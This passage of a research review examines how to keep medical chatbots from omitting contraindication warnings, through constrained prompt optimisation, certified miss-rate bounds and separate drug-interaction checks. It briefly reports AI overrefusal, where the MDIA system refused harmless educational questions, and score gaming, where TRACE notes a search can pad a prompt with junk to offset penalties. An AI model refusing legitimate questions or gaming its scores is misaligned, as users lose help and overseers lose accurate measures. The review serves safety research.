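1. Score the prompts in the pool.
2. Pick four prompts to rewrite, favouring those with a high J.
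3. Have a language model summarise each prompt's failures, grouped by requirement.
4. Have a language model write two new versions of each prompt, using the summary and the current weights.
5. Score the new prompts, and use the costs of the prompt with the highest J to update the weights.
6. Keep the six best prompts for the next round.

Every weight starts at 1 and has to stay between 0 and 10. The update is

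new λᵢ = old λᵢ + 4 × (Cᵢ − τᵢ)

Suppose that the limit for missing pregnancy warnings is 5%, and that the best prompt in the first round omits the warning in 40% of the relevant cases. The weight becomes

1 + 4 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 2.4

Suppose a rewrite adds 0.15 to the task score but raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points. At a weight of 1, it raises J by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the search ranks it higher. At a weight of 2.4, it lowers J by 0.09. Once the best prompt omits no warnings, the weight falls by only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per round. A low limit therefore makes the weight rise quickly and fall slowly, which seems right for a dangerous omission.

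CAPO can measure violations of each requirement on a separate set of cases, so ordinary cases don't dilute the failures that involve a rare danger. A developer can also add a requirement partway through a search, which could be useful when a regulator adds a warning to a drug's label. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues added a length limit after six rounds and set its starting weight to zero. The weight then rose until the violations stopped.

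### How well the adaptive weights worked

Most of the experiments involved customer service agents in airlines, retail and telecoms. An agent had to complete the customer's task while limiting transfers to human staff, unnecessary tool calls and the length of the system prompt. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of domain and model. The initial prompt, GEPA and an older optimiser called APO each did so in only one. GEPA and APO both used fixed, equal weights, but the methods also tried different numbers of prompts, so CAPO's adaptive weights may not explain the whole difference.

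Fixed weights can also be too strict. Dong and colleagues separately trained the parameters of a small model, Qwen3-8B, under fixed penalties. With the stricter penalties, it met all the retail limits but completed only 2.5% of the tasks, down from 25% before training.

CAPO's results look less secure when examined closely. On airline tasks with GPT-5.1, CAPO scored 45%, while the initial prompt scored 55% but broke two of the limits. This contradicts Dong and colleagues' statement that CAPO's best compliant prompt was at least as accurate as the initial prompt in every setting. With GPT-5-mini on the same tasks, CAPO's excess tool calls were at 104.9%, just under the limit of 105%. That test had 20 tasks and a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be over the limit.

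Another experiment is closer to medical warnings because it limited two opposite errors at once. A chatbot had to solve maths problems, refuse harmful requests and avoid refusing harmless ones that only sounded harmful:

| Result (%) | Limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | – | 93.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
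| Harmless requests refused | 12 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Overlong answers | 15 | 78.1 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Errors in counting characters | 10 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

CAPO met all four limits but lost about three points of accuracy. A medical version could set separate limits on missing and irrelevant warnings.

Such a version would need a good judge, because CAPO is sensitive to errors in its measurements. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs behind the weight updates, the airline and telecom prompts each broke at least one limit. LLM judges make more systematic errors. With the error rates of Ren's judge, which rejected 16.0% of met criteria and passed 32.1% of unmet ones, a prompt with a true miss rate of m would appear to have a miss rate of

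0.160 × (1 − m) + 0.679 × m = 0.160 + 0.519m

so even a perfect prompt would seem to omit 16% of the warnings. No prompt could meet a 5% limit, and the weight would keep rising.

A limit that can't be met can also make other behavior worse. When Dong and colleagues tightened the airline limit for excess tool calls from 100% to 50%, the weight reached its cap of 10 and the excess was still 92%. Transfers to human staff rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations. A medical prompt under similar pressure might reduce its missing warnings by deflecting questions instead of answering them.

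If no prompt meets the limits, CAPO returns the one with the highest J, so a developer has to check the result before using it. CAPO still failed to meet some limits in a test with nine constraints, and a full list of drug warnings would be far longer. Dong and colleagues caution that prompt optimisation doesn't replace hard safeguards for high-stakes actions.

### Keeping several prompts instead of one

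A developer can also avoid setting weights during the search by keeping a Pareto front, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats. One prompt beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the 1,000-case example, both prompts stay on the front because the new one has the higher overall score and the old one has the lower miss rate. Someone then has to choose between them, but can see that keeping the warning lowers the overall score by 0.0038.

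The Pareto front sets no minimum standard, so every prompt on it may be unacceptable. Dong and colleagues tested MOPO, an optimiser that selects prompts in this way, and the prompts it returned didn't meet all the limits in any of the six customer service settings. On the chatbot task, it exceeded the limit for refusing harmless requests by only two requests out of 128. Fronts also become less selective as the number of measures grows. If 50 warnings are scored separately, a prompt that is better than all the others on one of them stays on the front however badly it does on the other 49.

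### When one prompt has to serve several goals

Even with a good objective, the search has to produce a single prompt that satisfies every part of it. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) show how this can fail. They extended TextGrad to tune a prompt for an LLM judge that rated summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured success by how closely the judge's ratings tracked human ones, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

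Tuning a separate prompt for each criterion raised the average correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. In six of eight set-ups, tuning one prompt for all four criteria never improved on the initial instruction, which was simply to rate from 1 to 5.

Darshan and Divekar identify two causes, vague feedback and interference between instructions. When a language model wrote feedback on one criterion at a time, another model rated the feedback 9.0 out of 10 for focus, but the rating fell to 3.7 when the feedback had to cover all four criteria at once. To test interference, they combined the best instruction for each criterion into one prompt. The average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, which was worse than the initial prompt. Relevance improved, but consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105.

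A medical prompt could have the same problem if its instructions for pregnancy, kidney disease and drug interactions were tuned separately. Each might work alone but fail when combined with the others. However, the judge in these experiments had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may handle a long list of instructions better. CAPO also groups failures by requirement, which might keep the feedback more focused, though Dong and colleagues didn't measure that.

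### A hard limit and the number of cases it needs

The strictest option is to reject every prompt whose miss rate is above the limit, then choose the best of the rest:

maximise S(p), subject to m(p) ≤ τ

If the tuning objective requires the warnings before it scores anything else, no gain elsewhere can make up for missing ones. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making AI agents' decisions auditable, recommends this order, with hard gates for non-negotiable requirements and a weighted score for everything else. It argues that a search can game a single weighted score, for instance by adding junk content that earns enough points to offset a penalty.

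Testers can only estimate a prompt's true miss rate from a sample. A strict gate on a small sample can reject good prompts, as Han and Kim found, but it can also accept bad ones. A prompt that omits a warning for 5% of the patients who need it has a 36% chance of handling 20 relevant cases without a miss (0.95²⁰).

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, offer a statistical solution. They designed it for prompts that filter out malicious text, but the same calculation works for any yes-or-no failure. Applied to a medical warning, their simpler procedure would be:

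1. Generate a fixed set of candidate prompts from training cases.
2. Run every candidate on a separate set of relevant cases and count the misses.
3. Calculate an upper bound for each candidate's true miss rate, using a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. Discard every candidate whose bound is above the limit.
5. Return the remaining candidate with the highest score, or none if all of them failed.

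When a prompt has no misses, the formula is simple. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, n has to be large enough that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 299 cases. The number rises if the prompt makes any mistakes, or if the developer picks it from several candidates, because one of them may have been lucky. Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. These are the resulting numbers of relevant cases:

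| What the test found | To show a miss rate below 5% | To show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no misses | 59 | 299 |
| One prompt, one miss | 93 | 473 |
| One prompt, two misses | 124 | 628 |
| Best of 20 prompts, no misses | 117 | 597 |

The 20 relevant cases in the 1,000-case example are far too few. Even with no misses, they would show only that the miss rate is below 14%, or below 45% if there were just five cases. If 2% of ordinary cases need the warning, a developer would have to collect about 15,000 ordinary cases to find 300 relevant ones. Writing 300 relevant cases would be much easier, but the bound would then apply only to patients who resemble the invented ones.

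The 300 cases must also differ from one another, since running ten cases 30 times each provides little evidence about other patients. If they cover 100 different warnings with three cases each, the 1% bound applies only to the average miss rate across warnings. For any single warning, three successes out of three are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%.

Judging errors weaken the bound further. If a judge overlooks 32.1% of missing warnings and physicians recheck every answer it flags, a test with no confirmed omissions in 299 cases would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the omission rate, rather than 1%.

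In the experiments by Jawad and colleagues, every prompt that passed the procedure stayed within its limit on new test data. But the limits were between 10% and 30%, at 90% confidence, which would be very lax for a contraindication. With these limits, the simpler procedure found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings.

A developer can't fix such a failure by studying the misses, rewriting the prompt and testing it again on the same cases, because the bound would no longer be valid. Jawad and colleagues also developed a version that allows rewriting by limiting how much information from the test cases reaches the search. This version found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings.

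### Evidence from medicine

The closest medical test of a changed objective used it to train a model, not to tune a prompt. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, had a model with 7 billion parameters write eight answers to each question, scored the answers against a large database of drugs and diseases, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The score multiplies three parts:

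s = (physiological safety) × (plausibility) × (1 − severity of the worst drug interaction)

Multiplying the three parts penalizes a low score on any one of them much more than averaging does. An answer that scores 0.9 on the first two parts but combines two drugs with an interaction severity of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, whereas the average would be 0.63. The formula also uses the worst interaction, so harmless pairs don't offset a dangerous one.

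Physicians found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the trained model's answers, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on ordinary human preferences. The share of answers that passed a separate rule-based check for contraindications and other hazards rose from 65.2% to 86.4%. All the scenarios were synthetic.

These results mainly concern harmful recommendations. An answer that suggested a suitable drug without its pregnancy warning could still score well. The interaction penalty might also discourage some warnings. The scoring program ignores drugs mentioned in negative statements, such as "do not take ibuprofen", but it might count "be careful with ibuprofen" as a recommendation.

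None of the other methods has a direct test on missing medical warnings either:

| Method | What researchers tested it on | Tested on missing medical warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (Mukherjee and Tanjim) | Coding, maths, refusals and other general tasks | No |
| Fixed weights with stability (Kolbeinsson and colleagues) | Questions about patient records | No |
| Multiplied penalty in training (Abdullah and colleagues) | Synthetic clinical scenarios | No, mainly harmful recommendations |
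| Soft penalty past a limit (*Lark*) | Length of agents' strategies | No |
| Adaptive weights (Dong and colleagues) | Customer service, chat, privacy and coding | No |
| Pareto front (MOPO, as tested by Dong and colleagues) | Customer service, chat, privacy and coding | No |
| Certified hard limit (Jawad and colleagues) | Filters for attacks and data leaks | No |

A first test could use an existing method. A developer could run CAPO with the miss rate for pregnancy warnings as one of the quantities it tries to keep low, then use a few hundred new cases to compare the resulting prompt with one from an ordinary search.

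### A constraint covers only the warnings on the list

The main objection to all these methods is that a constraint protects only the warnings someone thought to measure. If a developer remembers pregnancy but forgets kidney disease, the search will optimise the prompt for pregnancy warnings, possibly while weakening kidney warnings. The developer may also trust the prompt more because it passed a safety test.

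Drug labels already contain many of the warnings a developer would need to list. Abdullah and colleagues took their drug facts from sources such as DrugBank, which supplied entries for more than 14,000 drugs. A developer could turn each label statement into a pair of test cases, one with a patient who needs the warning and one with a similar patient who doesn't.

This is a good reply for known drug dangers, but testing them all would take many cases. A service that discusses 100 drugs with five important contraindications each would need about 150,000 cases to show that the miss rate for each of the 500 warnings is below 1%, even if the model never made a mistake. A developer would probably have to reserve the strictest tests for boxed warnings and test the rest in groups, where a good average could again hide a warning that the model often misses.

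Labels also help little with omissions that aren't about drugs, such as failing to say which symptoms mean a patient should go to hospital. Clinicians would have to write those requirements.

Someone also has to decide how many missed warnings are acceptable, which is not a technical question. *TRACE* treats the weights in a score as governance decisions that need version records and audits. A limit on how often a model can miss a warning about harm to a fetus, whether 1% or 5%, should be treated the same way.

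A prompt can meet a limit on missing warnings by making the model give every warning to every patient or refuse to answer. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several models that answers clinicians' questions. Before the system writes a document such as a patient leaflet, it must check drugs against the patient's condition. When the developers extended this check to every kind of task, the overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50 cases, because the system began refusing educational questions that only mentioned a drug.

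## Can a separate check catch a missing contraindication without adding too many warnings?

A separate check can catch many missing contraindications because it examines the finished answer, whichever prompt produced it. It checks the drugs in the answer against what the patient has disclosed and a drug-safety source. In a test on real hospital prescriptions, one such check found about 70% of the problems, and about a quarter of its alerts were false. False alarms matter because doctors override most drug alerts. Showing fewer, better-chosen alerts seems to help, but the evidence comes from hospital software, not from chatbots that advise patients.

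### One question, step by step

Suppose a 67-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she takes Coumadin for an irregular heartbeat and that her doctor has just prescribed Bactrim for a bladder infection. She asks whether to take the Bactrim with food. The draft answer covers food and finishing the course, but not the interaction between her two medicines. Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, a blood thinner, and Bactrim is a brand of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, the combination carries a severe risk of bleeding.

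A contraindication check that also covers drug interactions would work as follows:

1. Extract the drugs and patient facts from the conversation and the draft answer. Here these are Coumadin, Bactrim, her age, the irregular heartbeat and the bladder infection.
2. Map the names to a standard vocabulary such as RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Coumadin becomes warfarin, and Bactrim becomes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.
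3. Look up each drug against the patient's conditions, and each pair of drugs against each other, in a drug-safety source.
4. Rank the results by severity, and drop any that the draft already covers.
5. Add a warning, ask the patient a question, or block the answer.

The mapping step prevents some odd mistakes. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that one of the largest collections of drug interactions lists "warfarin" and "Coumadin" as unrelated drugs. A check that relied on that entry would miss a patient taking the same blood thinner twice under different names.

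The ranking should come from the drug-safety source where possible. UpToDate, for example, puts interactions that need no action in category B, those that need monitoring in C, those that may need a change of treatment in D, and combinations to avoid in X. *DART* (2025), which describes a collection of Italian drug documents, instead uses a language model to rate each pair as absent, minor, moderate or major. Models can rate severity poorly. In the study by Ceylan and colleagues, only 80 of GPT-5's 726 alerts (11%) concerned pairs in UpToDate's categories D and X. GPT-5 also reported 21 contraindicated pairs but rated 9 of them as only major.

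For the woman prescribed Bactrim, the check should put a warning at the top of the answer, because she may already have the tablets. The warning should say that Bactrim can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding, that she should phone the prescriber or her warfarin clinic before the first dose, and that she should not stop warfarin on her own. The prescriber or clinic may choose another antibiotic or test her blood sooner. Blocking the answer would be worse, because she could still take the tablets without seeing the warning.

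### When the patient leaves out a fact

Now suppose she writes only that she takes "a blood thinner". Blood thinners differ in their interactions, so the check should prompt her for the drug's name. If she doesn't mention a blood thinner, the check has only Bactrim to look up. A program that treats unmentioned drugs as drugs she doesn't take will find no interaction and pass the answer.

The check therefore needs to record each fact as present, absent or unknown. When a serious danger depends on an unknown fact, the check can ask about it or add a conditional warning, such as one that begins "If you take warfarin". *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for hospital pharmacists that handles missing facts this way. If a drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease but the record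 has no kidney results, the system reports an "information gap" instead of approving or rejecting the dose. The paper's results don't show how many of these reports were useful.

A chatbot can't ask about everything. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole alone would prompt questions about pregnancy, kidney disease, allergies and several other medicines. One way to choose is to let p be the chance that an unstated fact applies to this patient, h the harm that a warning would prevent if it does, and c the cost of one more question or warning. The question is worth asking when

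p × h > c

A question or warning is worth adding when the probability that the contraindication applies (p), multiplied by the harm of missing it (h), exceeds the burden on the reader (c). If h is 1,000 and c is 5, in arbitrary units, p has to be above 0.5%. A question about pregnancy would easily meet that threshold for a 28-year-old woman but never for a 70-year-old man. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but using rough estimates is better than asking every user every question. The burden c also rises with each warning already in the answer, because the reader's attention is limited.

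### Rules, labels and models compared

Developers can build the check in three main ways. A rule-based database holds fixed entries for drugs, conditions and combinations. A retrieval system finds passages in drug labels and has a language model apply them to the patient. A language model can also review an answer from memory, either its own or another model's.

Zhu and colleagues compared several of these designs. They checked 100 inpatient records from a hospital for five kinds of problem: the reason for the drug, its dose, contraindications, special populations such as older patients, and interactions. A senior pharmacist using the new system's drug database found 37 problems. The comparisons were the hospital's own rule-based software, which staff had maintained for over 20 years, and the same pharmacist's earlier review from memory. For a separate test, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write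 over 1,000 prescriptions that deliberately broke the instructions in package inserts.

| Check | Test | Problems found (%) | Alerts that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | Real records | 45.9 | 0 |
| Rule-based software | Real records | 67.6 | 47.9 |
| Model with drug database | Real records | 70.3 | 25.7 |
| Model from memory | Synthetic prescriptions | 52.3 | 60.7 |
| Model with whole package insert | Synthetic prescriptions | 76.5 | 42.4 |
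| Model with drug database | Synthetic prescriptions | 95.0 | 20.8 |

On the real records, the old software found 25 problems and the new system found 26. The improvement was almost entirely in false alarms, which fell from 23 to 9. The old software missed every problem that involved a special population, because facts such as frailty or poor kidney function were often in free-text notes that its rules couldn't read. Most of the new system's false alarms were about the reason a drug was used. For example, it flagged saline used to flush a drip line because package inserts don't list that use.

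The comparison probably overstates how well the new system performs. The pharmacist who set the correct answers had used the system's database, so both could miss a danger that was missing from it. Zhu and colleagues tested language models on building such a database from 100 drug documents, and the models captured about 85% of the facts that a pharmacist had extracted by hand. The synthetic test was also easier than real practice, because each error contradicted a specific passage in an insert.

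Blotske and colleagues note that rule-based software, when queried, finds every interaction in its database. Among n drugs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a patient on eight drugs has 28, and a program can look up all of them each time. Language models are less thorough. Given lists of four to six drugs, each containing one interacting pair, three older models found the pair 69% to 80% of the time. They missed roughly 20% to 30% of the pairs that doctors should avoid altogether. The second range is approximate because two sets of figures in the paper disagree slightly.

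Retrieving a drug's label helps if the retrieved passage names the patient's condition. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models questions about contraindications, with a passage either from Wikipedia and research abstracts or from the drug's American label. When the label named the condition, the label passage raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. When it didn't, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Larger models would probably do better, but a passage that omits the relevant danger can mislead them too.

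The part of the label that the system searches also matters. The contraindications section named only 2.6% of the contraindications in the researchers' reference database, while the whole label named 22.9%. Many of those missing from the contraindications section were in boxed warnings, general precautions and the section on specific populations. But Zhu and colleagues got worse results when they gave a model a whole insert than when they gave it selected facts. It may therefore be best to search the whole label but give the model only the parts that concern the patient.

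### AI review of real patient records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested medication reviews by gpt-oss-120b, which had no reference source. The model reviewed the coded records of 277 patients from north-west England, and an expert clinician graded the problems it identified and the changes it proposed.

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and only 12 of the 71 who didn't. It identified exactly the right problems in 121 of the 206 patients. In another 28, everything it flagged was correct but it missed something else. Its full review, including proposed treatment changes, was correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Sensitivity here measures whether the model flagged a patient who had any problem, so a check with 100% sensitivity could still miss a contraindication.

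A larger share of the alerts would also be false among ordinary patients. Normand and colleagues deliberately included many patients with likely medication problems, so three-quarters of the sample had one, and only 12 of the model's 218 alerts were false. If 5% of patients had a problem and the model performed equally well, 1,000 patients would produce 50 correct alerts and about 161 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the alerts would be false.

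Even those rates may be optimistic, because the clinician saw the model's output while reviewing each patient, which probably encouraged agreement. The model was also inconsistent. Over ten repeated runs, patients it had not flagged initially stayed unflagged only 63% of the time.

Most of the model's mistakes came from poor judgement about context. Of 178 failures, 25 were factual errors. In another failure, the model recommended restarting a whole series of heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. A drug database wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because the recommendation follows standard guidelines but ignores her frailty and likely goals of care.

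Models also seem to struggle when a danger is only implied. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests whether models can choose the safest medicine in 2,443 simulated consultations. They did worse on drug interactions than on contraindications, particularly when the conversation didn't make the interaction explicit. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review, reports that models often detect many interactions but also raise many false alarms, and that connecting them to a knowledge source can improve reliability.

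Model review seems to work best when a person also reviews the case, which doesn't happen when a patient uses a chatbot at home. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* compared models with pharmacists on cases from 16 specialties. According to the summary in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, model screening and human review together found significantly more medication errors than either did alone. Normand and colleagues also describe a trial in Nairobi covering 39,849 clinic visits, in which clinicians with a GPT-4o "safety net" made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

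### Having a model revise its own answer

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, describe a method called MuSeR, released that November. It has a model look for omissions in its own answers:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes 100,000 medical questions, most of them with incomplete details, as real questions often are.
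2. The model drafts an answer to each question.
3. The model reviews its draft with three prompts. One lists eleven kinds of information the user may have left out, including pregnancy, current medicines and past reactions. Another covers safety, including contraindications, interactions and patients at higher risk. The third concerns how well the answer suits the reader.
4. Each review produces instructions for improving the draft, such as a reminder to warn about a drug interaction.
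5. The model rewrites the draft to follow the instructions.
6. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to include the extra content from the start.

The trained model doesn't run a check each time a patient asks a question. A developer could use the same review prompts to add that check, but Zhou and colleagues evaluated only the trained models.

The full method raised Qwen3-32B's HealthBench score from 46.1% to 63.8%. More than half of that gain came from first training the model on a stronger model's answers, and self-refinement then added 7.2 points. Removing the prompt about missing information lowered the score by 2.7 points, while removing the safety prompt lowered it by only 0.4.

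The safety review may have added few important warnings, or many that barely raise the HealthBench score. The prompt about missing information also covers pregnancy and other medicines, so it could have made up for some of the loss. Without a count of missing contraindications before and after refinement, we can't tell which of these explains the 0.4 points.

A related experiment shows why a check should inspect the final answer. When Zhou and colleagues added the review's instructions to the model's reasoning and let it continue to an answer, the model often didn't follow them. Having the model rewrite the draft directly raised the HealthBench score from 60.9% to 63.8%. A developer who finds "warn about warfarin" in a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that the answer includes the warning.

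Self-review also can't supply a fact the model lacks, and a model may overlook the same danger twice. In NOHARM, review by a different model worked somewhat better than self-review. The model would be most likely to include the warfarin warning if it had to compare its answer with a database entry.

### Where the check can go wrong

Mistakes in the first two steps affect every later step. In the British records, gpt-oss-120b misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart medicine isosorbide mononitrate, as an anti-clotting drug in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. Looking up the name in a standard drug dictionary should prevent such errors.

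A check can have the correct drug names and still reach the wrong conclusion. A woman in the same study had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The model flagged the second prescription as a duplicate and recommended stopping it, even though its system prompt explained that doctors combine tablets this way. A record may also list a medicine that the patient never took or has since stopped.

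Drug databases are incomplete and inconsistent. Blotske and colleagues caution that references may differ on whether an interaction exists or how severe it is. National labels also differ, as the case of lisinopril showed. A developer who combines several sources will miss fewer dangers but get more alerts, unless there is a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

Differences in wording can also hide a match. The reference database that Rayeed and colleagues used may list "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", while a label lists "myasthenia gravis". A program that requires identical names would miss this match. Matching broader terms would catch it, but could also apply a warning about one kind of liver disease to every other kind. Rayeed and colleagues suggest looking up the specific condition rather than relying on a broad match. If the danger is severe, a cautious developer might prefer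 to have the program ask the patient.

Supplements and non-prescription drugs are easy to miss. The woman on warfarin may not think to mention ibuprofen or St John's wort, although ibuprofen can increase her risk of bleeding and St John's wort can weaken warfarin's effect. Supplements also have no prescription labels, so a system that reads only those labels can find the interaction only on the other drug's label. Even for drugs, Rayeed and colleagues found American labels for only 472 of the 574 they studied.

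A check can also find the right danger but recommend the wrong response. One patient in the British study was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model identified the interaction but recommended withholding methotrexate, which could have brought back a serious illness. It should have recommended specialist advice. For another patient, it proposed stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging an alternative, which would have left her at risk of pregnancy. The safest warnings often tell patients whom to call and how soon, and leave any change of treatment to that person.

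### Why more warnings can make people less safe

People can stop paying attention to warnings if they see too many. Hospitals have decades of experience with this because their prescribing software alerts doctors when an order looks dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of all alerts and 56% to 96% of drug interaction alerts. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose.

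A doctor who overrides an alert may still have taken the danger seriously. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), as the alert recommended. They may not always have followed through, but these overrides are consistent with the doctors having read the warning.

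Many overrides are also correct. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often to be appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The software had already filtered out many unimportant interactions, and doctors accepted 40% of its alerts, near the top of the range in the review of 23 studies.

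### When software blocked warfarin and the antibiotic

If doctors override most alerts, a hospital could make alerts about dangerous prescriptions harder to override. The University of Pennsylvania tried this with the two drugs from the earlier example, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes the trial, which assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either an ordinary pop-up that they could easily dismiss or an alert that stopped the order until they phoned the pharmacy.

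The stronger alert worked better than the pop-up. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 stronger alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 pop-ups (14%). But the stronger alert also delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed warfarin and two who needed the antibiotic. The hospital's review board ended the trial after six months, although Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of the four.

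A chatbot that withholds an answer could cause similar delays. The woman with the bladder infection still needs an antibiotic, and an untreated infection can spread to her kidneys. Blocking is easier to justify when the chatbot's answer recommends a contraindicated drug, because the program can replace the recommendation with a safer one. When a doctor has already prescribed the drug, a prominent warning and a reason to call today are probably better than withholding the answer.

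### Choosing warnings by severity and by patient

The best way to deal with too many alerts is to show fewer. A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested this on 9,887 patients. The units switched, one after another, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, they gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations than before. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few, so the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of removing unimportant alerts.

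Limiting a check to severe warnings may not be enough to prevent too many of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Some alerts were false because the software did not use patient data, such as the heart-rhythm measurements that determine whether certain drug combinations are dangerous. Others concerned drugs given too far apart in time for the interaction to matter. Almost half of all the alerts came from prescribing two kinds of blood thinner together, so refining one rule could have removed many of them.

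Tailoring warnings to the patient looks promising but has less evidence. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appeared only when a genetic test showed that the patient would break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), well above the usual rate for interaction alerts. They accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% for those who had.

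The clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could do so again. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* applies similar reasoning, using records that a patient tolerated a drug to find false allergy alerts. A filter has to suit the kind of danger, however. Dismissing warnings because of past tolerance makes sense for allergies but not for pregnancy, because a drug such as lisinopril can harm a fetus even if the patient has taken it safely for years.

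None of these studies tested chatbot warnings to patients. Patients are less likely than doctors to get used to dismissing an alert, because a patient may see it once while a doctor may see it many times a week. But patients are also less able to pick out the important warning in a list, and a frightening list might lead someone to stop a medicine they need.

There is little evidence on how patients read long warnings from chatbots. In Yu and colleagues' study of diabetic kidney disease, readability formulas rated the average answer from all six chatbots above an American sixth-grade reading level, a common target for health information. Zhou and colleagues' trained model scored lower for communication than the original, and they suspect this was because its answers were longer. These results suggest that added warnings could make answers harder to use, but neither study measured whether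 patients noticed, understood or followed a warning.

### A specific warning is not a disclaimer

A simple way to tell a specific warning from a stock disclaimer is to change the drug and the patient and see whether the warning still fits. "Ask a healthcare professional before taking any medicine" would fit almost any answer, while a warning that Bactrim can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin would fit very few. The Bactrim warning identifies the danger, connects it to this patient and gives her a reason to call before the first dose.

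Automatic reviews can easily mistake a general disclaimer for a specific warning. The safety prompt in MuSeR instructs the model to add warnings about interactions and contraindications, but also suggests that it clarify "this advice is general" and encourage a consultation. An answer could therefore satisfy part of that review without mentioning the dangerous combination. Instead of accepting a disclaimer, a contraindication check should require the draft to name the drug, the condition or other drug that makes it dangerous, and what the patient should do.

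When the check finds nothing, the system can still state specifically what is uncertain. Rayeed and colleagues recommend that a system tell the user which source it searched if that source has no relevant information. For a herbal supplement, the system could tell the user that the database has no entry for it, that this doesn't show it is safe with warfarin, and that a pharmacist can check before they take it.
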